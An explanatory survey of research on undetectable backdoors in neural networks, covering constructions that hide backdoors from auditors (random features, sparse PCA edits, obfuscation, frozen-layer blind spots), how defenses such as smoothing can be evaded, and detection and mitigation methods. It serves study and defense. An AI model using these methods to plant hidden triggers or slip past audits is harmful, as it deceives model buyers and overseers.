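Few modern networks use cosines. A more common unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a simple ReLU network. Its first layer again consists of random Gaussian lists gᵢ. The network averages ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over all features and answers yes if the average exceeds a threshold. Training determines only this threshold.

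Here Snoogle draws the gᵢ from a distribution that is slightly stretched in one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input numbers. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ vary more. The larger negative values still become zero, but the larger positive ones raise the average above the threshold. The backdoor can therefore turn a no into a yes, but not a yes into a no.

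Finding such a direction is the sparse version of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. When there are about as many features as inputs, even an unaltered cloud looks stretched in some directions by chance, and a modest deliberate stretch is hard to distinguish from these. There are far too many small groups of inputs for a tester to check each one separately.

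The hardness of sparse PCA rests on the planted clique conjecture. In a population of a million people, where each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest group who are all friends with each other will have a few dozen members. Someone could secretly pick a few hundred people and make them all friends. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect this, as long as the group is small compared with the square root of the population, which is 1,000 here. The conjecture is a less secure foundation than the lattice problems because it assumes that typical cases are hard, while the lattice proofs only need the hardest cases to be hard.

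The ReLU backdoor is also less useful to its owner than it seems. For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. If the secret direction doubles the variance, adding a change of length 2 along it raises the average to about 1.20. Even in a clean network, a change of the same length in any direction at right angles to the input raises the average to about 0.89. A customer therefore needs the key only if the threshold falls between 0.89 and 1.20.

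### What the key is worth

In the random Fourier features backdoor, Activate adds the same key to every application, so a client can find the key by subtracting the original application from the altered one. The client can then flip the decision on any application, or sell the key to others. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both impossible to see, like this one, and impossible to copy, like the signature backdoor.

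One leaked pair of applications would also let the bank prove that the backdoor exists. The bank could compute ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for a few features and check whether the results are close to half-integers. In an honest network, the chance that ten of them are all within 0.01 of a half-integer is about one in 10¹⁷. Even without such a pair, a bank that keeps its records might notice the same unusual offset recurring in otherwise unrelated applications. The Old Dominion team also raise this risk. The theorem doesn't rule out either kind of detection, because it covers only the model and not the applications people submit to it.

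An attacker may not need the key to the CLWE backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with the best that an efficient outsider can do. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage. They report that the CLWE backdoor's strength is below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider without the key can therefore efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as the key holder's.

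The Python experiment makes this easy to believe. A random fake key flipped about half of all decisions. If fake keys succeed roughly independently, a customer who can query the model and tries five of them will flip the decision about 97 percent of the time, so the real key saves the customer some guessing.

This does not contradict the 2022 paper, which notes that the key's change is far smaller than the √D or so needed for naturally occurring adversarial examples. That figure comes from a geometric theorem about all classifiers, which shows that an adversarial example is usually *no farther away* than about √D, and a particular classifier can have much closer ones.

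Because the backdoor is undetectable, honest classifiers of this kind must be just as fragile as backdoored ones. If an outsider's search worked noticeably more often on backdoored networks than on clean ones, it could be used to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out. So the bank can't tell whether Snoogle planted this backdoor, but it would have had much the same problem with this kind of classifier if Snoogle had been honest.

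The construction also has only one hidden layer and relies on training never changing it, whereas training adjusts every layer in most networks. With a key of length 20, random changes of about 0.025 to each first-layer weight the backdoor uses, or 2.5 percent of the weights' typical size, would shift the inner products by about half a turn, and the features would no longer flip together. This is only a rough guide because real training doesn't change weights at random, but a backdoor that depends on such precise values can tolerate little further training.

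## Do the proofs reach deep and pretrained networks?

Between 2024 and July 2026, four groups of researchers tried to extend white-box undetectability beyond networks with a single frozen hidden layer. Each group had to define a clean model, and the value of its result depends largely on that definition.

### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that an honest company trains a network however it likes and then obfuscates it before release, to protect its trade secrets and training data. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand the code.

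Kalavasis and colleagues rely on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no one can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. iO works on circuits that compute with bits, so they convert the network into such a circuit, obfuscate it, and convert the result back into a network.

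A backdoored model and a clean one differ on the triggers, so iO alone can't hide which is which. A standard cryptographic argument gets around this with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random string of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Consider three programs:

- the clean classifier h, padded to the same size as the others
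- h with an extra branch that takes over when G, applied to certain bits of the input, gives r, a random string written into the program
- the same program with r = G(s), where s is Snoogle's secret.

G can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so a random r almost never has a matching input. The branch in the second program then never runs, and iO makes the obfuscated versions of the first and second programs indistinguishable. The third program differs from the second only in where r came from, which no efficient test can determine. So the obfuscated versions of the first and third programs are also indistinguishable, even though Snoogle can trigger the branch in the third. If the branch also requires a valid signature, customers who buy triggers can't make new ones.

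This gives a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had left open for natural training methods. Training followed by iO is hardly natural, though, and while cryptographers know how to build iO from well-founded assumptions, nobody can run it efficiently enough for practical use. The honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits. If Snoogle delivered an obfuscated network while every other vendor delivered ordinary weights, the bank could refuse it. The theorem would matter much more if obfuscation became standard practice, because the bank would then have to accept obfuscated models from everyone.

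Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and think it unlikely that every training procedure allows white-box undetectable backdoors. For example, if a procedure uses no randomness, anyone with the training data can repeat it and compare the weights.

They also extend the backdoor to language models. Text has no least significant bits to hide a key in, so they assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

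### A hidden direction under added noise

Most models that people download are posted as ordinary trained weights, without obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a May 2026 paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton, addresses this case. Its attack starts with a benign image classifier and edits only the final fully connected layers, which turn a list of image features into a score for each class.

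In the last layer, each class has a list of weights w, with one weight per feature. Snoogle picks a secret direction s with few nonzero entries and replaces w with

w + η + ξs,

where η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry, and ξ is a single random number with variance σ². The class that Snoogle wants the model to choose gets the largest ξ. Snoogle also searches for a small change to the pixels, at most 24 of 255 brightness levels each, that pushes the image's features along s. The target class's score then rises more than the others. If there are several fully connected layers, similar edits pass the signal from one to the next.

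The noise η is needed only for the proof. The clean reference is the same benign model with noise alone, w + η. A tester who knows w can subtract it and divide by τ, which leaves standard Gaussian draws if the model is clean and draws stretched along s, with extra variance θ = σ²/τ², if it is backdoored. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, and the 2022 ReLU backdoor also relies on that problem being hard. If it is hard, every efficient test's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider. The assumption doesn't specify a rate, so this guarantee is weaker than one of negligible advantage.

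On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5 percent of images for a ResNet-18 and 99.6 percent for a vision transformer.

### Is the noisy copy the right comparison?

The team defends using the noisy copy as its reference by arguing that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. The noisy copy classifies inputs the same way the benign model does, so a sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't distinguish the noisy copy from the backdoored model must either pass both or raise false alarms about clean models.

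An auditor has good reason to reject this argument, because honest developers don't normally add Gaussian noise to a finished classifier. An auditor who refused every model with such noise would stop the attack while turning away few honest models. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares two noisy models rather than a noisy model and an untouched one. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection, that the backdoored model is no longer being compared with a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

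An auditor who has the original file can subtract it from the released one and see that somebody edited the model. According to the theorem, the auditor still can't tell whether the edit hides a direction. That would be the important question if honest vendors routinely added noise, perhaps for privacy. Today an auditor mostly wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the model, and comparing the two files is enough to find that out.

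The claim that the noisy copy is clean also has a smaller gap. The team writes that the copy agrees with the original on every input, but the lemma covers only inputs that the original classifies by a sufficient margin. In the experiments, the two agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 percent of images. The gap matters less than the choice of reference, because random noise is unlikely to create a backdoor.

A more serious problem with the experiments is that the backdoored models are noticeably less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 averaged 78.3 percent accuracy, compared with 86.8 percent for its noisy reference. The standard deviations across ten runs were 4.3 and 0.6 points respectively, so a tester who flagged every model below 85 percent would usually be right. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the theorem's guarantee can't apply to these models.

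The values of θ used on this ResNet-18 are far larger than the proof allows. The proof needs θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where d is the number of features, k is the number of nonzero entries in s, and t is the number of edited lists. Here d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, which gives about 17. The team used values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k, so at least 9,200. They point out that θ/k doesn't grow systematically with the width of the layer, which is compatible with the condition holding as the width goes to infinity. But if we ignore constant factors, the width would need to be a number with more than 700,000 digits for √(log d / t) to reach even 419, the lowest value of θ/k.

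With θ at 9,200, an auditor who has the original weights can easily find the secret direction. After the auditor subtracts those weights, the noise in each list has a squared length of about 512τ², while the planted part averages 9,200τ². Most of the ten lists would therefore lie close to a single line, which ordinary PCA would find. The same calculation applies to the vision transformer. The accuracy test would be much less useful there, because the backdoor lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points.

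The team also ran three published detectors, which had an average advantage of only 0.12. This is evidence that those detectors miss the attack, but it doesn't show that the theorem's guarantee applies to it.

### Directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial noise by strengthening a direction the network already represents instead of planting a random one. For example, a network that can tell cats from dogs must represent some direction from cats to dogs.

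Before training, they insert an extra linear layer just before the output layer. After training, they fit a linear classifier that separates this layer's activations on the source class from those on the target class. They take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, set all but its largest entries to zero, and use the result as the key. They then stretch the extra layer's weights along the key and merge the layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture. To trigger the backdoor, they search for a pattern of pixels that moves an image's activations along the key. They did this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

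Merging two linear layers doesn't change the model's outputs. If the layer's weights were independent Gaussian draws, the stretch would also produce exactly the kind of distribution used in the 2022 ReLU backdoor. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that trained weights are not independent, but assume they are close enough for the method to work.

They don't prove that the backdoor is undetectable. They describe detection as telling apart two unknown distributions, one of clean weights and one of altered weights, and conjecture that nobody can do this in practice. The rest of their evidence comes from experiments, in which they report high success rates and a negligible loss of accuracy. They tried five defenses, including pruning inactive neurons, adding noise to the weights and two kinds of trigger inversion, and none removed the backdoor without ruining the model.

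Telling two unknown distributions apart may be hard only because the tester lacks examples, not because the problem is computationally hard. Eggen and colleagues restrict their claim to buyers who have no clean model to compare with. An auditor who could train a few hundred similar networks would have such examples, and no one has proved that the comparison would fail.

The key is also much easier to guess than a random sparse direction. With ten classes there are only 45 pairs, and an auditor with labeled images could compute a direction for each pair much as the attacker did. Networks without a backdoor are sensitive to these directions too, so the planted one might not stand out, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

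Eggen and colleagues also conclude that every trained network has directions an attacker could exploit. If so, outsiders could look for them even in honestly trained models, and it is unclear how much more an attacker gains by planting one.

### A blind spot in a frozen layer

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa set out to prove that the key gives its holder an advantage. They still require a random first layer that training never changes, but allow many trained layers after it. The first layer multiplies a list x of n whole numbers by a matrix A of standard Gaussian draws, which gives a shorter list of m numbers. Programmers often compress data this way because random matrices roughly preserve the distances between points.

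Snoogle's key is a random list z of n entries, each 1 or −1. Snoogle draws every row of A so that its inner product with z is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so x and x + z are almost identical after the first layer, and the later layers have hardly any difference to work with.

In the earlier constructions, a small change to the input produced a different answer, whereas here a change that ought to affect the output has almost no effect. This could still do harm, for example by making an image-matching system treat two different pictures as the same. But given x + z, the model returns almost exactly what it would have returned for x, so the key can't produce a kind of behavior that the model doesn't already show on ordinary inputs.

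The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. If they could be any real numbers, anyone could use school algebra to find a nonzero z with Az = 0, because there are fewer equations than unknowns.

The later layers must also be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they can't stretch or shrink distances by more than fixed factors. Otherwise an outsider might find two inputs that a later layer merges, without solving the hard problem in the first layer. This requirement excludes the ordinary ReLU, so the theorem uses a "leaky" version that multiplies negative numbers by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. It also excludes any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, and therefore most ordinary classifiers.

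### How well the blind spot is hidden

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, it is 0.1. If the event is that a test outputs "backdoored", the difference is the test's distinguishing advantage. So the total variation distance is the best advantage any test can achieve, even with unlimited time.

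Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that the distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most Õ(√(m/n)), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption.

The distance is small because honest matrices already have keys. A key is a list of n ones and minus ones whose m inner products with the matrix are all close enough to zero. If κ measures how close they must be, each of the 2ⁿ possible lists is a key with probability roughly κᵐ, so an honest matrix has about 2ⁿκᵐ keys on average. This number reaches 1 when κ is about 2^(−n/m), and when κ is slightly larger, an honest matrix usually has at least one key. Snoogle's method produces each matrix with probability proportional to its number of keys, and most of the proof shows that this number varies little from one matrix to another.

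A simple test for the remaining difference is to square every entry of A and add up the results. The total averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for a backdoored one, because each of its rows has almost no component along z. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the averages are 1,000,000 and 999,900, but the total typically varies by about 1,400, so the test's advantage is only about 0.03.

That advantage is nearly useless for judging one model, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor with a thousand or more models from one vendor, each with its own first layer, could start to see a pattern. The 2022 random-features backdoor has the opposite strengths, since it hides only from efficient testers but gives them a negligible advantage.

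Only the backdoor's strength depends on the cryptographic assumption. Strength here compares how close an efficient outsider can bring two outputs with how close someone with the key can bring them. If lattice problems are hard, the strength grows like 2^(n/m), divided by factors for the network's size and the distortion in its later layers. In the paper's example, m is √n, the network has n^(1/4) layers, and the strength grows exponentially with m.

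For n = 10,000, this means m = 100 and ten layers, and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. Leaky units that multiply negative numbers by 0.01 can reduce this by a factor of 10²⁰ over ten layers, and the size of the network reduces it by another 10⁴. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed strength is then about a million if the trained weights don't distort distances at all. With the most distortion that the example allows, there would be no guarantee at this size, and the exponential growth would outweigh the losses only in larger networks.

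### Inputs that nobody can find

The theorem also implies that nearly all honest (untampered) networks of this type contain pairs of different inputs whose outputs are almost equal. A backdoored network always contains such pairs. If many honest networks had none, a tester with unlimited time could distinguish the two kinds of network by searching for these pairs, which the bound on total variation distance rules out.

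But if lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair in an honestly trained network, so the company that trained it can't find one either. Snoogle knows a pair only because it chose z first and built the matrix around it.

An auditor could not find such a pair with any feasible amount of testing, and a certificate that the network has none would almost always be false. Here the hidden property comes from ordinary random numbers, without an attacker, though it is only a near-coincidence between outputs.

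### Small experiments

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe their experiments as preliminary. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing. The frozen first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the network's output was an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the picture. A linear classifier using the embeddings was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so the later layers had learned something useful.

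Changing each pixel by one brightness level would be invisible, so they scaled z up before adding it to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. The theorem guarantees little at this size, because 2^(784/256) is only about 8. A tighter tolerance would bring the embeddings closer together but make the backdoored matrices easier to distinguish from honest ones. They left the total variation distance for this network to future work.

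They also planted much stronger keys in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The length of Az was a few ten-billionths for the planted key and between 0.03 and 0.13 for the best keys that three search methods could find. A matrix of this size without a planted key would almost never have such a good key, so a tester with unlimited time could detect the planting. The researchers think it plausible that efficient testers could not detect it, but leave the question open.

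### The four constructions compared

| Source | Architecture | Clean reference | Assumption | Undetectability | What the backdoor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, obfuscated after training | Honest network, also obfuscated | iO and one-way functions, plus steganography for language models | White-box, computational | Lets the key holder choose the output |
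| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | One benign model plus Gaussian noise | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box, computational, at an unknown rate | Sends triggers to a target class |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | Honestly trained weights, distribution unknown | The buyer has no clean model | Conjectured | Moves one class to another |
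| *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Deep networks with a frozen Gaussian first layer | Same training with an honest first layer | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for strength | White-box, statistical, up to about √(m/n) | Gives distant inputs nearly equal outputs |

No proof of white-box undetectability covers a transformer trained and released in the usual way. The iO theorem would apply only if the developers obfuscated the transformer. The sparse PCA theorem would cover only edits to fully connected layers at the end of the transformer, and only in comparison with a noisy copy. The statistical theorem requires a frozen first layer and later layers that preserve distances.

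## Can a backdoor be caught or disarmed without finding it in the model?

Sometimes it can. A bank that can't tell whether Snoogle's model has a backdoor may still be able to notice that a particular application is a trigger, or to compute an answer that a backdoor can't influence. Theorists have proved that both are possible under certain conditions. Catching triggers requires a model that is simple enough given how rare the triggers are. Disarming a backdoor requires the correct answers to follow a known mathematical pattern.

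### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues turn run-time detection into a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game must come from a fixed class, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves, and must answer 0 or 1. The attacker knows the defender's method. Play goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
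2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must disagree with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender must accept the clean pair and reject the backdoored one.

The defender gets the function's full description and can draw more inputs from the distribution. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does.

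The secret whitelist from the tax example fits this game better than the profile-cleaning service does. Snoogle builds an honest classifier, and then a random customer pays for a place on the list. Snoogle must alter the classifier so that it reverses its decision for this customer but for almost no one else.

The defender would have no chance if the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f. Suppose there are 2ⁿ equally likely inputs, and each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one of them. An attacker who already knew x* could choose the f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input, so that the backdoor changes the answer on x* to the usual 0. The rules allow this because the two functions disagree on only two inputs. Whether or not the function is backdoored, the defender then receives a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated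 random input, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

In the actual game, the attacker must choose f first, and f almost certainly answers 0 on the random trigger. To disagree, f* must answer 1 there, so its only 1 is at x*. The defender can win by rejecting any input that gets a 1, because an honest random input almost never would. (Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no such random draw restricts a deceptively aligned model.)

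### Relearning the function

How well a defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that approve only loans below some amount have a VC dimension of 1. For any single loan, one rule approves it and another refuses it, but no rule approves the larger of two loans and refuses the smaller. Linear classifiers with 100 features have a VC dimension of 101.

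Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is 1 minus an amount proportional to dε, with a minimum of one half, which the defender can achieve by guessing. A defender with unlimited time therefore almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender predicts what f would have answered on the input and compares that with the given function's answer. The defender may not have f, but f* agrees with f almost everywhere, so the answers in a small random sample from f* probably all match f's. The defender can relearn the function from that sample and predict the answer on the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues use a 1994 method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which learns from m − 1 labeled examples and predicts the label of one more with an error rate of at most d/m.

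The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no disagreements. With m ≈ 1/(5ε) examples, the chance that it contains one is at most one in five. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more come from samples containing a disagreement is less than one in 20,000.

That leaves the errors of the prediction method itself. They make the defender lose with probability at most 2d/m on a clean pair and 4d/m on a backdoored one, or 3d/m on average. The defender therefore wins with probability of at least about 1 − 3d/m, which is 1 − 15dε. For a class with d = 1,000, this gives:

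| Largest share of inputs changed (ε) | Sample size (m) | Confidence from relearning | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | No guarantee | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | No guarantee | 50.05% |

The limit comes from an attack that uses 1,000 inputs the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives 999 of them probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability. It labels the 999 at random and, if the trigger is one of them, flips the trigger's label. The other labels contain no information about the flipped one, so the defender sees a random labeling whether or not a label was flipped. At ε = 1/1,000, an input drawn with these probabilities is almost always one of the 999, so the defender can do barely better than chance.

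Labeling d inputs in every possible way takes 2ᵈ different functions. If every function in a class fits in R bits, the class has at most 2ᴿ functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. For neural networks with a million 16-bit weights, this upper limit is 16 million. With a VC dimension that high, a guarantee of 98.5 percent would require Snoogle to change fewer than about one application in 16 billion. If Snoogle whitelisted one person in a country of 300 million where each person had one file, the bound would guarantee nothing. The true VC dimension might be lower, which would help the defender.

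Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't relearn the function from scratch. The defender draws a random function h from the class, favoring those close to the given one, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The probability of drawing h is proportional to e^(−mt), where t is the share of inputs on which h disagrees with the given function. Replacing f with f* then changes the chance of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. So if functions drawn near f rarely get x* wrong, those drawn near f* rarely do either.

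This method's guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor, and it needs one draw instead of many rounds of learning. Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising for real backdoors, because a defender could approximate the draw by adding random noise to the model's weights.

### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so we can infer little from the theorem about what a real bank could do. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method works whenever ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

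Every efficiently learnable class meets this definition. In such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function accurately from labeled examples, so the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. The bank needs no labeled data of its own, because the suspect model supplies the labels. But to keep the defender's chance of losing to 1 percent, the proof uses 922 votes, so the bank would have to train 922 models. That may be impractical for a bank that outsourced the training of a single model.

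The defender can also win for some classes of functions that can't be learned efficiently. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions chosen at random. No efficient algorithm can learn them, because a random function's answers on some inputs contain no information about its answers on others. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f, and the defender wins by accepting everything. Christiano and colleagues prove this in a model where everyone can consult a shared random function. They conjecture that one-way functions would give a similar example in which every function is quick to compute.

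### An obfuscated circuit

If one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is possible, no polynomial-time defense against backdoors does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can simulate these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defense can work for all neural networks either.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key K and an input and returns a bit. To anyone without the key, the bits look like coin flips. This function is also puncturable, which means that whoever holds K can make a punctured key for x* that gives the right bit on every other input. The bit at x* still looks like a coin flip to anyone who has only the punctured key. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

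The attacker makes every input equally likely and chooses K at random. The proof compares three circuits, each obfuscated with iO:

| Circuit | What it contains | Its answer on x* |
|---|---|---|
| Original (f) | The full key | The right bit |
| Intermediate | The punctured key and a stored answer for x* | The right bit |
| Backdoored (f*) | The punctured key and a stored answer for x* | The wrong bit |

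The original and intermediate circuits give the same answer on every input, so iO makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in the stored bit. To tell them apart, a defender would have to recognize the right bit from the punctured key alone, which puncturing prevents. So no efficient defender holding x* can distinguish the original circuit from the backdoored one. Because x* is drawn at random, giving the defender the original circuit with x* is the same as giving it the original circuit with a fresh random input, which is the clean case of the game.

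The difficulty is purely computational. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the functions disagree on one input in 2ⁿ and the class's VC dimension grows only polynomially. A defender who had K could also win easily, by computing the right bit at x* and comparing it with the circuit's output.

The theorem rules out a single efficient method that works for every circuit. It doesn't show that an ordinary trained network is hard to defend, since training doesn't normally produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function.

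### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, each about one bit of the input. Each answer determines the next question, and the path ends at a leaf that gives the verdict. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k different questions receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. A tree that treats one customer specially needs enough questions to single that customer out, so the trigger leads to an unusually deep leaf.

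Christiano and colleagues prove that checking the depth is enough. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is below one in ten billion, and the defender accepts a 1 percent chance of losing. The defender then rejects any input that ends at depth 17 or more. Each leaf that deep receives less than one input in 100,000. Together these leaves receive less than 1 percent of inputs, so the defender rarely rejects an ordinary input.

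For the same reason, the random trigger x* almost certainly ends at depth 16 or less in the original tree. The two trees disagree on x*, so they also disagree on every input that follows the same path as x* in both trees. If x* ends at depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored tree, these inputs make up at least one in 2^(k + k*) of the total. Since the trees must disagree on fewer than one input in ten billion, k + k* must be at least 34. With k at most 16, x* must end at depth 18 or more in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects it.

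This defense takes one pass through the tree and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it uses how the model reached its answer. They want to find mechanistic defenses for richer classes, but an example by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual activity inside a model may not be enough.

Suppose a formula is true when the last two of its n input bits are both 1. A backdoored version is also true on one more input, the trigger, in which every bit except the last is 1. The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a part that checks whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1. That part almost never switches on, so a defender would notice when the trigger activated it. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate behaves unusually on the trigger.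 The defender would have to rewrite this formula to make the check visible. It is not known whether an efficient defense exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with n.

### Adding noise to the input

If the bank rejects a suspicious application, it still has to make a decision some other way, and mitigation can give it an answer to use. The simplest method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019 against adversarial examples. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on them, and takes the most common answer. If the trigger depends on a digital signature, the noise will almost certainly invalidate it, and the copies will get ordinary answers.

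Goldwasser and colleagues used the same idea in 2022 to "immunize" models while they are in use. Christiano and colleagues point out that this method's guarantee requires the model to satisfy a smoothness assumption.

The method has an exact guarantee. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of noisy copies get the winning answer, then the smoothed model gives that same answer on every input within a distance of

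R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian draw stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. A client whose application would otherwise get a refusal must change it by more than 0.64 to have any chance of approval.

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from a lecture by Neekon Vafa, describes two ways around this defense. First, an attacker can use a change larger than R. The bank could increase σ in response, but more noise blurs the distinctions the model needs to make, which pushes p toward one half and R toward zero. Second, the attacker can make the model give wrong answers on the whole neighborhood of a chosen input, so that its answers on the noisy copies are wrong too.

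Snoogle could corrupt a whole neighborhood of inputs without being conspicuous. If each input consists of 3,072 numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an input by about 5.5, while two random inputs are typically about 23 apart. Snoogle could therefore corrupt everything within a distance of 6 of one customer's file and almost never affect anyone else's. Real files cluster more than random ones, so it might have to be more careful. The model's measured accuracy would not noticeably change. An attacker can achieve the same thing by poisoning the training data.

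Smoothing fails here because it asks the model about inputs near the suspicious one, where an attacker has most reason to interfere.

### Correcting an answer with other answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model on inputs spread across the whole population and use its outputs to work out the answer for the suspicious input. Kaneko considers this the natural response for a defender who can't get representative examples of triggers.

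The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it wraps around at n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, we draw a random number u and compute

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The u's cancel, since (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the program computes 37 + 50 = 87, then 85 − 50 = 35, then 87 + 35 = 122, which wraps around to 22. This is the right answer to 37 + 85, and we got it without running P on that sum.

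If n is large, all three steps are right about 61 percent of the time, because 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. We can repeat the calculation with new values of u and take the most common result, without ever finding out which of P's answers were wrong. After 101 rounds, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 15 percent to about 1 percent, and after 501 rounds it is below one in a million.

The example assumes that the errors are scattered at random. A malicious programmer could instead make P wrong on every sum that starts with 37. That would affect only about 1 percent of sums when n = 100, but the step 37 + u would fail for every u. To guard against an attacker, the bank must make each question look like an ordinary random input, no matter how the attacker chose the input that the bank cares about. A model that is accurate on average will then answer most of the questions correctly.

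### What counts as a clean answer

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among the many models that are accurate enough. Their mitigator must be accurate, and its output must be essentially the same as that of a "canonical" clean model, which depends on the task but not on the model Snoogle supplied. Snoogle therefore cannot influence a particular customer's result beyond the margin that "essentially the same" allows.

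The guarantee holds only if the supplied model is accurate on average, which the bank can check with a modest number of random examples. The only security assumption is that the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, which is an assumption about the world rather than about Snoogle.

The setting differs from the run-time detection game in several ways:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
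|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task and the distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input under attack | Chance | The attacker |
| Defender's access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
| Labels in the population | Match a function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
| What the defender returns | Accept or reject | An answer, or a whole clean model |

The guarantee is more useful to a bank if it doesn't require the trigger to be random, since real attackers choose whom to help. But the defense then works only for tasks with the right structure.

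### Three kinds of structure

The strongest guarantee applies to functions of n inputs that are each 1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some group of the inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

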